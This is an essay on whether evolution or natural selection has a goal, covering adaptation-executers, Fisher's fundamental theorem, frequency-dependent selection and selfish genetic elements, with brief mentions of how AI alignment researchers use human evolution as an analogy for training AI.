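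A ship is a torpedo's target partly because the torpedo can miss it. Like Menezes's goal, "what lasts is what lasts" can't be missed, because it names no particular outcome. The defender could turn it into a real goal by saying what should last and for how long, for instance that each species should still exist in a million years. But selection often works against that goal, as it did with the variant that came to depend on a doomed food plant.

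Critics of Darwin have long made a similar complaint about natural selection. Frozen Evolution's *Natural selection and biological fitness are not tautological* describes the complaint that if fitness means the ability to survive selection, then it is a tautology to say that selection favors the fittest. *Fitness as a function* develops the usual answer, which is to separate an organism's reproductive success from the features that explain it. Dark moths left more descendants than pale ones in sooty English towns because birds found them harder to see on dark surfaces. That explanation could have turned out false, so it isn't a tautology.

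The same answer doesn't work for persistence as a goal. Particular things persisted for different reasons, such as camouflage, a toxin or a sealed nest, and these have no common target.

Statements that are true by definition can still be useful. Birch says this of the most general form of Hamilton's rule, which critics call a tautology with some justification. He compares it to saying that a candidate becomes president of the United States by winning more than 269 votes in the electoral college. Analysts can't predict the winner from that, but they can use it to break down the result. The idea of persistence may help biologists in a similar way, by leading them to ask what allowed a thing to last.

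### Do organisms inherit the goal?

Even if evolution had a goal, and that goal were inclusive fitness, organisms might not pursue it. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that organisms don't, and that people who think they do have confused the process of evolution with the minds it produced.

They argue that an animal's genes are in place from conception, before it has met any of the situations it will face, so its behaviour in those situations comes from mechanisms that selection built in earlier generations. That behaviour will raise its fitness only if the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to those mechanisms. In their words, an individual "meets the present only as a version of the past". Organisms are usually described as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers because they carry out inherited dispositions that once raised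 fitness.

The taste for sugar is the standard example. When calories were scarce, people who liked sweet food ate more of it and left more descendants. Sweets are now cheap, and the same taste leads to overeating and poor health. Someone who aimed for fitness would stop wanting sweets once they did harm, but the craving persists. Contraception is a more direct example. The desire for sex spread because sex led to children, and people who use contraception satisfy that desire without having children.

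Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against researchers who explained behaviour by its present effect on fitness. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, for example, had suggested that a species' various social systems might all come from one deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity. Tooby and Cosmides accept that behaviour often matches what would raise fitness. They compare this match to the fit between the coastlines of Africa and the Americas, a real pattern that needed plate tectonics to explain it. In new surroundings, Dunbar's rule would predict that people adjust their behaviour to have more children, whereas Tooby and Cosmides' view would predict that inherited dispositions keep working as before, whatever the result. People's taste for sugar and use of contraception fit the second prediction better.

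Selection did not make fitness itself a human motive, perhaps partly because nobody could have understood it. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that seeing how an adaptation leads to reproductive success takes abstract reasoning, and that people have had the necessary theory for less than two centuries. Selection works without the theory because it depends on what happens to each variant. Our ancestors could act on hunger, lust and affection for their children without knowing the theory.

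Some people reply that carrying out inherited dispositions is how an organism behaves, while raising fitness is why it has those dispositions. A chess computer also only executes instructions, yet we say it is trying to win. This is a fair point about explanation, but a chess program calculates how good its position is and picks moves that improve it, whereas most animals have nothing inside them that estimates their number of descendants. And if even suicide counts as a mistaken attempt to raise fitness, no behaviour could count as evidence against the claim that organisms try to raise their fitness.

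Much of the recent argument has been among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They discuss the question because they use human evolution as an analogy for training AI. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares argues that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value.

Kaj Sotala agrees that people don't pursue fitness but denies that evolution ever selected them to. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he imagines breeding 100 moths for pale wings. He lets all 36 of the palest breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate moths and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If each contributes a hundred copies of the wing-colour gene, the pale allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are the factors by which they multiplied,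 45 and 32.5. The breeder selected for pale wings, and these numbers only measure how strongly that selection favoured each allele. Sotala thinks the same holds when birds do the selecting.

The trait that selection favours can also change and even reverse. Once every bacterium in a population has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so cells that stop making it spread. Making the antidote then wastes energy too, and it disappears, after which making the toxin becomes an advantage again.

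On this view, people still have the desires selection gave them, for sex, children and much else, and have always weighed these against one another. Sotala points out that foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, often by infanticide or neglect. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended that way. He also cites a 2022 survey in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any.

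A commenter objected that the breeder, unlike the birds, starts with a preferred colour and arranges for moths of that colour to have more offspring. In nature, the surroundings determine which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction seem closer to the real target than any colour does. The commenter added that human desires have stayed much the same but now lead to fewer and fewer children.

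In his reply, Sotala accepts the weaker claim that a disposition simply does what it does, even where this no longer serves the purpose that explains its origin. But he rejects the stronger claim that modern people have abandoned what evolution selected them for, because he doesn't think evolution consistently selected for any one thing.

The commenter is right that the changes in moth colour have something in common, since each time the moths with the colour that spread left more descendants than the others. But that is what makes the change natural selection, so the rule for sorting variants stays the same even when the colour it favours changes. Sotala's conclusion about people also still holds, because we can explain why humans love their children by the effect of that love on fitness without supposing that parents have fitness in mind.

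Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* challenges the adaptation-executer view most directly, arguing that some people have consciously pursued something close to inclusive fitness. It mentions the old nobility's concern with bloodlines and the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply, and it takes the enormous number of humans alive as a sign of success. Hunger, lust and parental love could also have produced a large population, so its size doesn't show what anyone was aiming at. The nobles are better evidence, because a duke who schemes for heirs wants something much closer to fitness than a child who wants sweets does.

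## Does natural selection make populations fitter over time?

Even if organisms don't aim at fitness, natural selection could have a goal in the sense that it always increases some quantity. The obvious candidate is mean fitness, the average fitness of a population's members. It rose in every generation in the earlier example of a variant with a 10% advantage. If it rose in every population, people who believe in a fixed goal could say that the goal is higher mean fitness.

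### Wright's hills and Fisher's theorem

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement across an adaptive landscape. Each point on the landscape represents a population with a particular mix of alleles, and its height is that population's mean fitness. Natural selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak. This peak may be low, and the population can get stuck there if every route to a higher one first leads down. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) explains that Wright spent decades refining the landscape to support his "shifting balance" theory, in which chance fluctuations help small populations cross the valleys between peaks.

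Two years before Wright's landscape, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher had published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. For a population with separate generations, the theorem is

Δₛw̄ = V / w̄

where w̄ is mean fitness, Δₛw̄ is the increase in it due to natural selection, and V is the additive genetic variance in fitness. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is zero if all members of the population are equally fit. In sexual species, the additive part is the variance that remains if we give each allele a fixed effect on fitness and simply add these effects up. When organisms reproduce without sex and their offspring are copies of them, V is all of the genetic variance.

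The proof for that simple case takes two steps. If a type has share pᵢ and fitness wᵢ, its share changes by pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)/w̄ in one generation. Multiplying each type's change in share by its fitness and adding the results gives the increase in mean fitness, V/w̄. For the variant with a 10% advantage, V is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009, and dividing by 1.01 gives an increase of about 0.0009, which matches the rise in mean fitness from 1.0100 to 1.0109.

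A variance can't be negative, so Fisher's theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls. Wright read it that way and cited it in support of his landscape. But Frank and Slatkin (1992) recount in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that Fisher detested the landscape. He objected that selection acts on individuals, whereas Wright's equation treated selection as if the species' average condition governed it. He also pointed out that a species can't keep growing or shrinking for long without overrunning the world or dying out, so its average growth rate has to stay close to zero. He later protested that he had never written about mean fitness in Wright's sense.

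For decades nobody could explain how Fisher could believe both this and his theorem. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, solved the puzzle by dividing the change in mean fitness into two parts:

Δw̄ = Σ wᵢ Δpᵢ + Σ pᵢ′ Δwᵢ

In the first part, the types' shares change but each type keeps its old fitness. In the second, the fitnesses change, and each change is weighted by the type's new share (pᵢ′). Fisher attributed only the first part to natural selection, and his theorem is only about that part. He attributed the second to the environment, which for him included the weather, competitors, crowding and even the mix of other genes in the population. Price blamed the confusion on Fisher's habit of leaving out the words "due to natural selection" when he wrote about increases in fitness.

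On this reading the theorem is true of almost any large population, but it doesn't imply that populations improve. Price concluded that selection always makes a species fitter for "the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Because the standard of fitness keeps changing, mean fitness is about as likely to fall under natural selection as to rise. Price was disappointed and hoped someone would find a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard. Anyone who believes evolution has a fixed goal needs such a theorem too.

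### A population that selection makes worse off

Gardner's example of spreading selfishness shows how the two parts can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that a share p of a population is selfless and the rest is selfish, and that offspring are copies of their parents. Everyone benefits from selfless neighbours, but a selfish animal always has one more offspring than a selfless one:

selfless: 1 + 3p

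selfish: 2 + 3p

Mean fitness is then 2 + 2p. If 90% of the population is selfless, selfless animals have 3.7 offspring, selfish ones have 4.7, and the mean is 3.8. In the next generation, the selfless share falls to 0.9 × 3.7/3.8, or about 87.6%, and mean fitness falls to about 3.75.

The variance in fitness was 0.9 × 0.1 × 1² = 0.09, so by Fisher's theorem natural selection raised mean fitness by 0.09/3.80, or about 0.024. But everyone then had fewer selfless neighbours, which lowered mean fitness by about 0.071. Overall, mean fitness fell by about 0.047.

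The same thing happens in every later generation. Mean fitness is about 2.70 after ten generations and 2.02 after seventeen, and it keeps falling towards 2, the lowest value it can have in this population. Over the whole decline from 3.80, selection in Fisher's sense adds a total of 0.9 to mean fitness, while the worsening social environment reduces it by a total of 2.7.

This is an example of frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common each type is. According to *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018), Wright himself was the first to notice that it can lower mean fitness. In the paper's model, a new type has an advantage while it is rare, but its fitness falls as it spreads. Suppose that the common type always has 8 offspring and the new one has 10 − 4p, where p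 is now the new type's share. Mean fitness starts at 8 and climbs to 8.25 when the new type makes up a quarter of the population. The new type still has 9 offspring at that point, so it continues to spread, and mean fitness falls. The process stops when the new type makes up half the population and both types have 8 offspring. On Wright's map, the population has moved over the top of the hill and back down to its starting height.

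Real populations can also stay the same despite constant selection. In many bird species, the number of eggs in a clutch is partly heritable and birds with larger clutches have higher fitness, yet clutches don't seem to be getting larger. Frank and Slatkin discuss a possible explanation by Cooke and colleagues. If more aggressive birds win larger territories, and larger territories support more eggs, selection favours aggression. But the total area is fixed, so when all the birds become more aggressive, their territories are no larger than before. Tougher competition cancels each generation's gain from selection.

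In another version of this explanation, birds become better at raising eggs on a given area of land. The population then grows until crowding cancels the advantage, so clutch size stays the same but there are more birds. Fisher expected natural selection to have mainly this effect, which suggests that population size might be the quantity that always rises. However, selection can reduce population size too. Svensson and Connallon use a model in which each type's growth rate depends on how many animals of each type are competing with it. Imagine an aggressive type and a meek type with these growth rates per head, where A and M are their numbers:

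aggressive: 1 − 0.002A − 0.0005M

meek: 1 − 0.001M − 0.003A

On their own, the meek animals settle at 1,000. A few aggressive newcomers would then multiply at a rate of 0.5, because meek rivals hardly bother them. They replace the meek type completely, but they hinder one another so much that selection leaves the population settled at 500, half its earlier size.

### Combinations that mating breaks up

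Mean fitness can also fall when each combination of genes has a fixed fitness. In 1964, the statistician Patrick Moran studied populations in which two genes jointly affect fitness. According to Deakin's *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (1973), Moran proved that mean fitness in these populations depends on more than allele frequencies, that a population can reach equilibrium away from a peak of mean fitness, and that mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

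A simplified case shows why. Suppose that one gene has alleles A and a, another has B and b, and each organism carries one copy of each gene. The matched combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 2, while the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have a fitness of 1. At the start, half the population is AB and half is ab, so mean fitness is 2. The organisms mate at random, and each offspring is equally likely to inherit each gene from either parent. Half of all matings are between AB and ab, and half of their offspring are mismatched, so a quarter of the next generation is mismatched and mean fitness falls to 1.75.

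Natural selection now favours the matched organisms, which make up 75% of the population but contribute about 86% of the offspring's genes. But mating splits up so many matched combinations that only about 68% of the offspring are matched, and mean fitness falls again, to about 1.68. All four alleles have stayed at exactly 50%, so a map of allele frequencies can't show the fall in mean fitness.

Fisher's theorem still holds here because the additive variance is zero. Organisms with A are no fitter on average than those with a, and the same is true of B and b. In Fisher's sense, natural selection contributes nothing to mean fitness, although it clearly favours some organisms over others.

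In other models, selection leads populations to a point where every slightly different variant would do better. For example, suppose birds live on an island where most seeds are medium-sized. Selection favours medium-sized beaks until nearly every bird has one. If competition for medium-sized seeds is then fierce enough, a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak will get more food than the others. Selection has brought the population to a fitness minimum, and from there it may split into a large-beaked branch and a small-beaked one. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, uses such cases to show a further problem with Wright's picture, which is that populations can come to rest on a slope or in a valley as well as on a low hill.

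### Four kinds of maximisation

People who study animal behaviour still often assume that natural selection maximises fitness, while most population geneticists doubt it. Birch suggests that the two groups may have different claims in mind. A claim about maximisation can concern the mean fitness of a population or the fitness of each organism in it. It can also concern where populations stop or which way they move. This gives four claims:

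| What natural selection would do | A case in which it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Bring populations to rest only where mean fitness is at a maximum | The new type that gets in its own way spreads until mean fitness is back to 8, past the maximum of 8.25 |
| Push mean fitness upwards, even if something else stops it reaching a maximum | Selfishness spreads and mean fitness falls from 3.80 towards 2 |
| Bring populations to rest only where each organism has the best traits available to it | The sickle-cell allele persists although it makes some people ill |
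| Push populations towards a state in which each organism has the best traits available to it | Three types replace one another in an endless cycle |

The claims about individual organisms are more plausible than the claims about mean fitness. When every animal in Gardner's population is selfish, each has 2 offspring, and one that became selfless would have only 1. Each animal is therefore doing the best it can, given what the others do, even though mean fitness is as low as possible. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. People who say that natural selection maximises fitness may mean only that populations tend to reach this state.

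Sickle-cell disease is a problem even for this weaker claim. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist malaria, people with two copies become seriously ill, and people with none lack this protection. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both alleles in the population. When two people who each carry one copy have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. The population can stay in this state indefinitely, even though many of its members lack the best available combination of alleles.

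The biologist Peter Hammerstein replied that such a state is only a temporary stop, like one on a streetcar line. Sooner or later a mutation might make people resistant to malaria without also causing disease, and natural selection would spread it. On this theory, the last stop is a Nash equilibrium. Birch accepts the reasoning but points out that it depends on suitable mutations arising and on the environment staying the same long enough for selection to spread them.

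Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to justify the assumption about individual organisms more directly in a project called Formal Darwinism. He proved that when every organism has the best available traits, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on, and no available alternative that it would favour. The converse also holds. But Birch argues that this doesn't tell us where populations settle, using an example Grafen had raised. Suppose organisms with one copy each of two alleles have the best traits, and the whole population consists of such organisms. Selection has nothing to act on, yet half of the next generation will have two copies of the same allele and therefore worse traits.

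### What the partial increase means

Gardner thinks Price was wrong to be disappointed. On Gardner's view, Fisher's theorem matters because it covers only the part of the change that produces adaptations. He takes it to show that natural selection adapts individuals, and that it adapts them for higher fitness. In the population of selfish and selfless animals, someone who expects animals to look designed to maximise their own fitness will correctly predict that selfishness spreads, while someone who expects the population to maximise its mean fitness will predict the opposite. Gardner concludes that models like Moran's refuted only the idea that adaptation works "for the good of the species".

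Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives reasons for Fisher's choice of which changes in fitness to attribute to natural selection. One is that natural selection has no foresight. Changes in each type's fitness happen after selection has acted, so Grafen argues that they shouldn't count as part of its effect at that moment.

Grafen's other main reason is that mating rearranges genes. Suppose that plants with two different alleles of some gene are shorter than plants with two copies of either allele. If the plants start fertilising themselves, the mixed plants become rarer and average height rises. This happens even if all the plants are equally fit, in which case natural selection can't be the cause. Mating can change mean fitness in the same way, so a sensible measure of selection has to leave such changes out. This seems right, and it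 explains why Fisher didn't count every change in mean fitness.

Grafen also has a good answer to people who care only about the total change in mean fitness. In one of his simulations, animals compete as "hawks", which fight over food, or "doves", which share it or retreat. Crowding keeps the population the same size, so mean fitness is always exactly 1. In the first generation, selection raises mean fitness by about 0.0017 and the other changes lower it by the same amount. Hawks still spread from 10% of the population towards 50%, and someone looking only at mean fitness would miss this.

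Fisher himself had an equation for the total change, as Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, points out:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

Here M is mean fitness measured as a rate of growth, W is the additive variance, D is the rate at which the environment gets worse, and C is a constant that sets the strength of crowding. Mean fitness can stay at zero while the gain from selection equals the loss from a worsening environment. Fisher gave this equation only ten pages after the theorem, apparently to keep readers from thinking that mean fitness must always rise. Grafen's more detailed version has two extra terms. One is for new mutations, which lower mean fitness by making organisms more varied. The other is for selection against extreme individuals, which raises mean fitness. Fisher's theorem leaves out this effect of selection, so Grafen concedes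 that Fisher was "not quite right" to equate additive variance with the effect of selection.

Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that the first part of the change should be called "the effect of natural selection". Birch objects that selection, by making some alleles more common, often changes how much those alleles contribute to fitness. In 2008 Okasha suggested describing the first part more carefully, as the effect of natural selection in a constant environment. Birch considers this description empty in exactly the cases that matter. In Gardner's population, for example, selfish animals are part of everyone's environment, so selection can't favour them without making that environment worse.

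Okasha's later view is also cautious. According to Gardner's (2019) review of his book, Okasha warns that the theorem gives no firm basis for conclusions about cumulative evolution. Wilson's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that Okasha thinks we can't presume that natural selection typically produces adaptations, because the models in which it does rely on restrictive assumptions.

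Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, explains why the two sides keep disagreeing. Price's division is an application of a rule that holds for any product, whether or not causes are involved:

Δ(bx) = b Δx + x′ Δb

Economists use the same rule to split the gap in average pay between two groups into a part due to differences in education and a part due to differences in what people earn with the same education. The algebra becomes a claim about causes only when someone decides what to hold fixed. Fisher asked what would have happened to mean fitness if the alleles' frequencies had changed but their average effects had not. Frank considers this a legitimate question and thinks Fisher anticipated modern methods of causal analysis, but sees no way to settle the dispute over whether the isolated effect is useful or misleading.

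We can ask both questions about Gardner's population. If each type had kept its old fitness, the spread of selfishness would have raised mean fitness by 0.024. But if there had been no selection between the types, with all the animals leaving equal numbers of offspring from then on, the population would have stayed 90% selfless. Its mean fitness, calculated under the original rules, would have stayed at 3.80. Compared with that, selection lowered mean fitness by 0.047. Fisher's question is better for explaining why selfish animals spread. The second comparison is more relevant to whether natural selection has higher mean fitness as its goal, because it includes selection's effect on the population's future.

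Frank also compares natural selection with the training of AI models, which adjusts each of a model's parameters according to how changing it alone would affect performance. The comparison works for a single step. But developers usually keep the same measure of performance throughout a training run, whereas in Gardner's population the fitness of each type changes every generation.

### Could some other quantity always rise?

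Natural selection doesn't always increase mean fitness or population size, and no quantity that depends only on a population's make-up always increases under it. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, bacteria with only the antidote and bacteria with neither can replace one another in a cycle. When the population returns to its original make-up, any such quantity returns to its original value, so it can't have risen at every step.

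In Fisher's sense, however, natural selection makes a positive contribution at every step of the cycle. This is possible because we measure each contribution using the fitnesses at that step, which have changed by the next. We can add up the contributions, as with the 0.9 in Gardner's population, but the sum doesn't measure how fit the population has become. Baez (2021) shows in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that, in a suitable geometry, the variance in fitness is the square of the speed at which a population's make-up changes, so a population with differences in fitness must be changing, though not necessarily getting fitter.

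If organisms reproduce asexually and each type's fitness is fixed, a population's mean fitness rises until only the fittest type is left. Birch recommends looking for conditions like these instead of a law that covers every population. When biologists find a trait that is close to the best available, they can ask what kind of mating, mutation and environment allowed selection to produce it. Where selection always increases a quantity like mean fitness as far as it can, it has a goal in a weak sense. But that goal depends on special conditions, so it can't be the fixed goal of evolution as a whole.

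Organisms can still have apparent goals. Gardner can explain a selfish animal's behaviour by what it gains over its neighbours, equally well when the population is declining. But it would be a mistake to attribute the animal's goal to natural selection. Each selfish animal looks designed to have as many offspring as possible, yet selection leads to a population in which every animal has 2 when all could have 4.

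## Is anything in evolution able to enforce one goal on all its parts?

Nothing stopped selfishness from spreading through Gardner's population, and people who deny that evolution has a fixed goal think evolution generally works this way. Each allele spreads or disappears according to how many copies it leaves in its own population at the time. No later step reverses a change because it harms a goal of the whole. Evolution could therefore have a single goal only if all its parts happened to favor the same outcome, or if something forced them to.

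The critics claim that evolution as a whole has nothing like the body's ways of dealing with cells that don't cooperate. This goes further than saying that selection is blind. The cells in a human body are also blind to what the body needs, yet these controls keep them working together for most of a lifetime.

In *An Alien God* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that there are as many separate evolutions as there are reproducing populations. Foxes look well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits look well designed to escape foxes, whereas nobody builds a toaster with one part that sends electricity to the coils and another that blocks it. The conflict makes sense because fox alleles compete only with other fox alleles, and rabbit alleles only with other rabbit alleles.

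Suppose faster foxes catch more rabbits, so an allele for speed spreads among foxes. Slow rabbits now die more often, so an allele for speed spreads among rabbits too. The foxes may end up catching the same share of the rabbits as before, although both species spend more energy on muscle. Each allele spread because it helped its carriers, but the second change cancelled the benefit of the first.

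Genes in the same organism can work against one another, so selection does not enforce a single goal even within a species. *Thou Art Godshatter* overstates the unity of selection when it claims that, within each species, selection favours only inclusive fitness.

### When does an organism have one purpose?

Okasha argues that to treat an organism as an agent with a goal, we have to assume that it has unity of purpose. This means that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, the organism's fitness or perhaps its inclusive fitness. The idea comes from how we understand people. A person's goals should more or less fit together, and their actions should generally further those goals. With too many conflicts, we can no longer say what the person is trying to do.

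Biologists can describe the function of a single trait, such as a meerkat's alarm call, whatever the animal's other traits are for. But if we say that the meerkat wants to warn its companions, we are talking about the whole animal, so it matters whether its traits work together.

An organism's behaviors sometimes serve different goals. Okasha describes ants infected with a liver fluke, a parasitic worm that has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening, an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The ant's foraging helps it survive and reproduce, while its climbing helps the fluke.

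The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has a similar conflict within its chromosomes. Normally, half of a male's sperm carry his X chromosome and produce daughters, and the other half carry his Y chromosome and produce sons. Males with one variant of the X produce no working Y-carrying sperm, so they have only daughters, all of which inherit the variant. These males also make far fewer sperm. Most of the fly's traits increase its number of offspring, but this one evolved because it benefits the X chromosome and the genes on it.

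### An allele that spreads and halves fitness

Most animals and plants have two copies of each gene and pass one to each offspring. Chance normally decides which one. Zanders (2022) explains this rule, Mendel's law of segregation, in *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel’s law?* Biologists call an allele or chromosome a driver if it gets into more than half of its carrier's gametes (sperm or eggs).

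Suppose a driver gets into 90% of the gametes of an organism with one copy. One copy does no harm, but two copies halve the organism's fitness. If the driver makes up 1% of the gene copies in a population of 10,000 and mating is random, about 198 organisms have one copy, one has two copies and 9,801 have none. If the organism with two copies contributes five gametes to the next generation and each of the others contributes ten, the driver is in 198 × 9 + 5 = 1,787 of the 99,995 gametes. Its share rises from 1% to about 1.8% in one generation. Under fair inheritance it would be in only 995 gametes, and its share would fall slightly.

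In general, if p is the driver's share now, its share in the next generation is

p′ = (0.5p² + 1.8p(1 − p)) / (1 − 0.5p²)

The first term in the numerator comes from organisms with two copies of the driver, and the second from organisms with one. The denominator is mean fitness. The driver's share reaches 26% after six generations, 70% after nine and more than 99% after fourteen. By then mean fitness has fallen from 1 to about 0.51, and it settles at 0.5 when every organism has two copies.

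The population can't easily recover. If a mutation brings back the old allele after the driver has replaced it, an organism with one copy has twice the fitness of all the others, but it passes that allele to only 10% of its gametes instead of 50%. On average, the old allele's share is therefore multiplied by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 each generation, so it soon disappears again. The driver then has no advantage, since it has no other allele left to displace.

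Drivers are one kind of selfish genetic element. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines these as stretches of DNA that can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or suffers. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes them as widespread across the tree of life, although biologists used to regard them as oddities.

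### Conflict without unfair inheritance

Genes can also conflict because they reach the next generation by different routes. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have a few genes of their own, which most plants inherit only through the seed parent. Making pollen therefore does nothing to spread these genes. Suppose a plant normally makes ten seeds and fathers ten more on other plants. A mitochondrial gene that stops pollen production, freeing enough resources for an eleventh seed, increases its own transmission by 10%. The genes in the cell nucleus, which pollen does carry, can now be passed to only eleven offspring instead of twenty.

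Mitochondrial genes cause male sterility in flowering plants. Wilson reports Okasha's view that we can think of this sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

Selection can favour different effects even from the two copies of one gene. In a few hundred genes in mammals and seed plants, how active a copy is depends on which parent it came from. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) describes the biologist David Haig's explanation. A gene may make a fetus take more food from its mother, which leaves less for her later offspring. Those offspring may inherit the same maternal copy, but they won't inherit the paternal copy if they have a different father. Selection therefore favours lower activity in the maternal copy of such a gene than in the paternal one. Data on these genes largely fit this prediction.

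Cancer is natural selection among the cells of one body. If a mutation makes a cell divide when it shouldn't, the cell leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and these inherit the mutation. In *Evolving to Extinction* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that cancer cells outcompete normal ones until the body dies. He concludes that multicellular organisms can exist only because powerful mechanisms prevent their cells from evolving. One of these is programmed cell death, in which a cell destroys itself.

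### The parliament of genes

Predictions that assume animals maximise their own fitness are right surprisingly often, given how common selfish elements are. Biologists have been especially successful at predicting the ratio of sons to daughters, even though many selfish elements distort it.

The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that most genes in an organism gain nothing from a selfish element but share the harm it does, so a mutation in any of them that disables the element can spread. These genes also greatly outnumber the ones that gain, so such a mutation is likely to arise. Leigh called this the "parliament of genes", although selection favours each suppressor separately.

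Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested Leigh's argument with mathematical models. Their basic model has an allele that increases its own transmission by distorting some trait of the organism. It gets into a share (1 + t)/2 of its carrier's offspring, so t is 0 under fair inheritance and 1 if every offspring receives it. The distortion also reduces the carrier's number of offspring by a fraction c. The allele spreads if

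c < t(1 − c)

which means that it gains more offspring through biased transmission than it loses through its carriers' lower fitness. A suppressor, an allele of another gene that switches the distorter off, has a cost s of its own. Once the distorter is common, the suppressor spreads if s is less than c.

Suppose a distorter of strength k gets into (1 + k)/2 of its carrier's offspring and reduces their number by k/2, while a suppressor reduces the number by 10%. A distorter of strength 0.6 gets into 80% of the offspring and reduces their number by 30%. It spreads because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is more than the 0.5 for an ordinary gene. The suppressor also spreads, because the 10% reduction it causes is smaller than the 30% it prevents. The distorter then loses its advantage and disappears. A distorter of strength 0.1 reduces the number of offspring by only 5%, so it escapes suppression but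 does little harm.

The weak distorter might not stay weak, because with these values a slightly stronger distorter always replaces a slightly weaker one. Once its strength passes 0.2, suppression reduces fitness less than distortion does, and suppressors start to spread. Scott and West also find this pattern in more specific models, including models of a driving X chromosome and of bacteria with genes that can move between cells.

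These results assume that a suitable suppressor soon arises. Scott and West therefore also studied populations in which new distorters and suppressors keep appearing by mutation. If both appear at the same rate per gene, and θ is the fraction of the genome that gains from the distortion, its average level over time is roughly

k × θ / (1 − θ)

for distorters that are harmful enough for suppressors to spread and that don't overlap in time. In women, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus would gain from a bias towards daughters, and Scott and West estimate that they make up about 4% of the genome. A distorter of strength 0.6 would then produce an average distortion of only 0.025. The size of the genome and the overall mutation rate make no difference, because they speed up both sides equally.

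Fruit flies provide good evidence for suppression. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes a driving X chromosome called *Paris* in *Drosophila simulans*. Over about two decades it spread from southeast Africa to the islands of the Indian Ocean and north as far as Egypt, leaving populations with too many females. Suppressors on other chromosomes followed within years and restored the normal sex ratio. Scott and West add that crosses between fly species can produce badly skewed sex ratios, because they separate drivers from the suppressors that had hidden their effects.

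Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, looked for suppressors of a different driver in *Drosophila melanogaster*. This driver kills sperm that carry a certain repeated stretch of DNA, yet it never exceeds 10% in wild populations. The researchers bred flies from 90 strains with flies that carried the driver, then counted how many of their sons' offspring inherited it. Only two strains seemed to lack the DNA that the driver targets, but more than half had suppressors. Males with the driver and one strong suppressor had about 225 offspring each, compared with 104 for males with the driver alone. A suppressor can therefore spread because it helps the males that carry it, without any tendency to favour the good of the species.

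Selection can favour a suppressor because of its position on the chromosomes, as well as because it reduces the driver's harm to the organism. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, found that a suppressor spreads faster if it lies close to the driver's location. A suppressor that is usually inherited with the driver's rival is itself passed on more often when it helps restore fair inheritance, because more of the rival's gametes survive.

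However, suppression doesn't always evolve. The driving X of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* is more than a million years old, and biologists have found no suppressor despite decades of searching. It reaches a frequency of about 30% near the US-Mexico border, and its distribution has hardly changed in 80 years. In experiments it has taken over populations and driven them to extinction. Other harmful effects on its carriers may limit its spread in the wild, but Price and colleagues describe both its stability and the lack of suppression as mysteries.

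They point out that a subspecies of this fly has completely suppressed a younger driver, so the species can evolve suppressors. They suggest that the old driver may have gone through repeated cycles of suppression and escape, gathering so many helper genes that it became very hard to suppress. The variant has more than 2,100 genes in regions where chromosomes rarely mix, which would keep the driver and its helpers together. If this is right, a long conflict can sometimes make suppression less likely.

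Scott and West's conclusion is also narrower than the phrase "parliament of genes" may suggest. They deliberately leave out selfish elements that can spread without distorting an organism's traits, such as transposons, pieces of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. Bendich and Rogers (2025) write in *The biological and evolutionary consequences of competition between DNA sequences* that parasitic DNA may make up most of the genome in organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and that defences against it vary greatly. The driver in the numerical example would also fall outside Scott and West's model, because its advantage doesn't depend on changing a trait. Their model therefore gives reason to expect organisms to behave as if they had one goal, but it doesn't show that all of an organism's DNA contributes to that goal.

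### How organisms came to have controls

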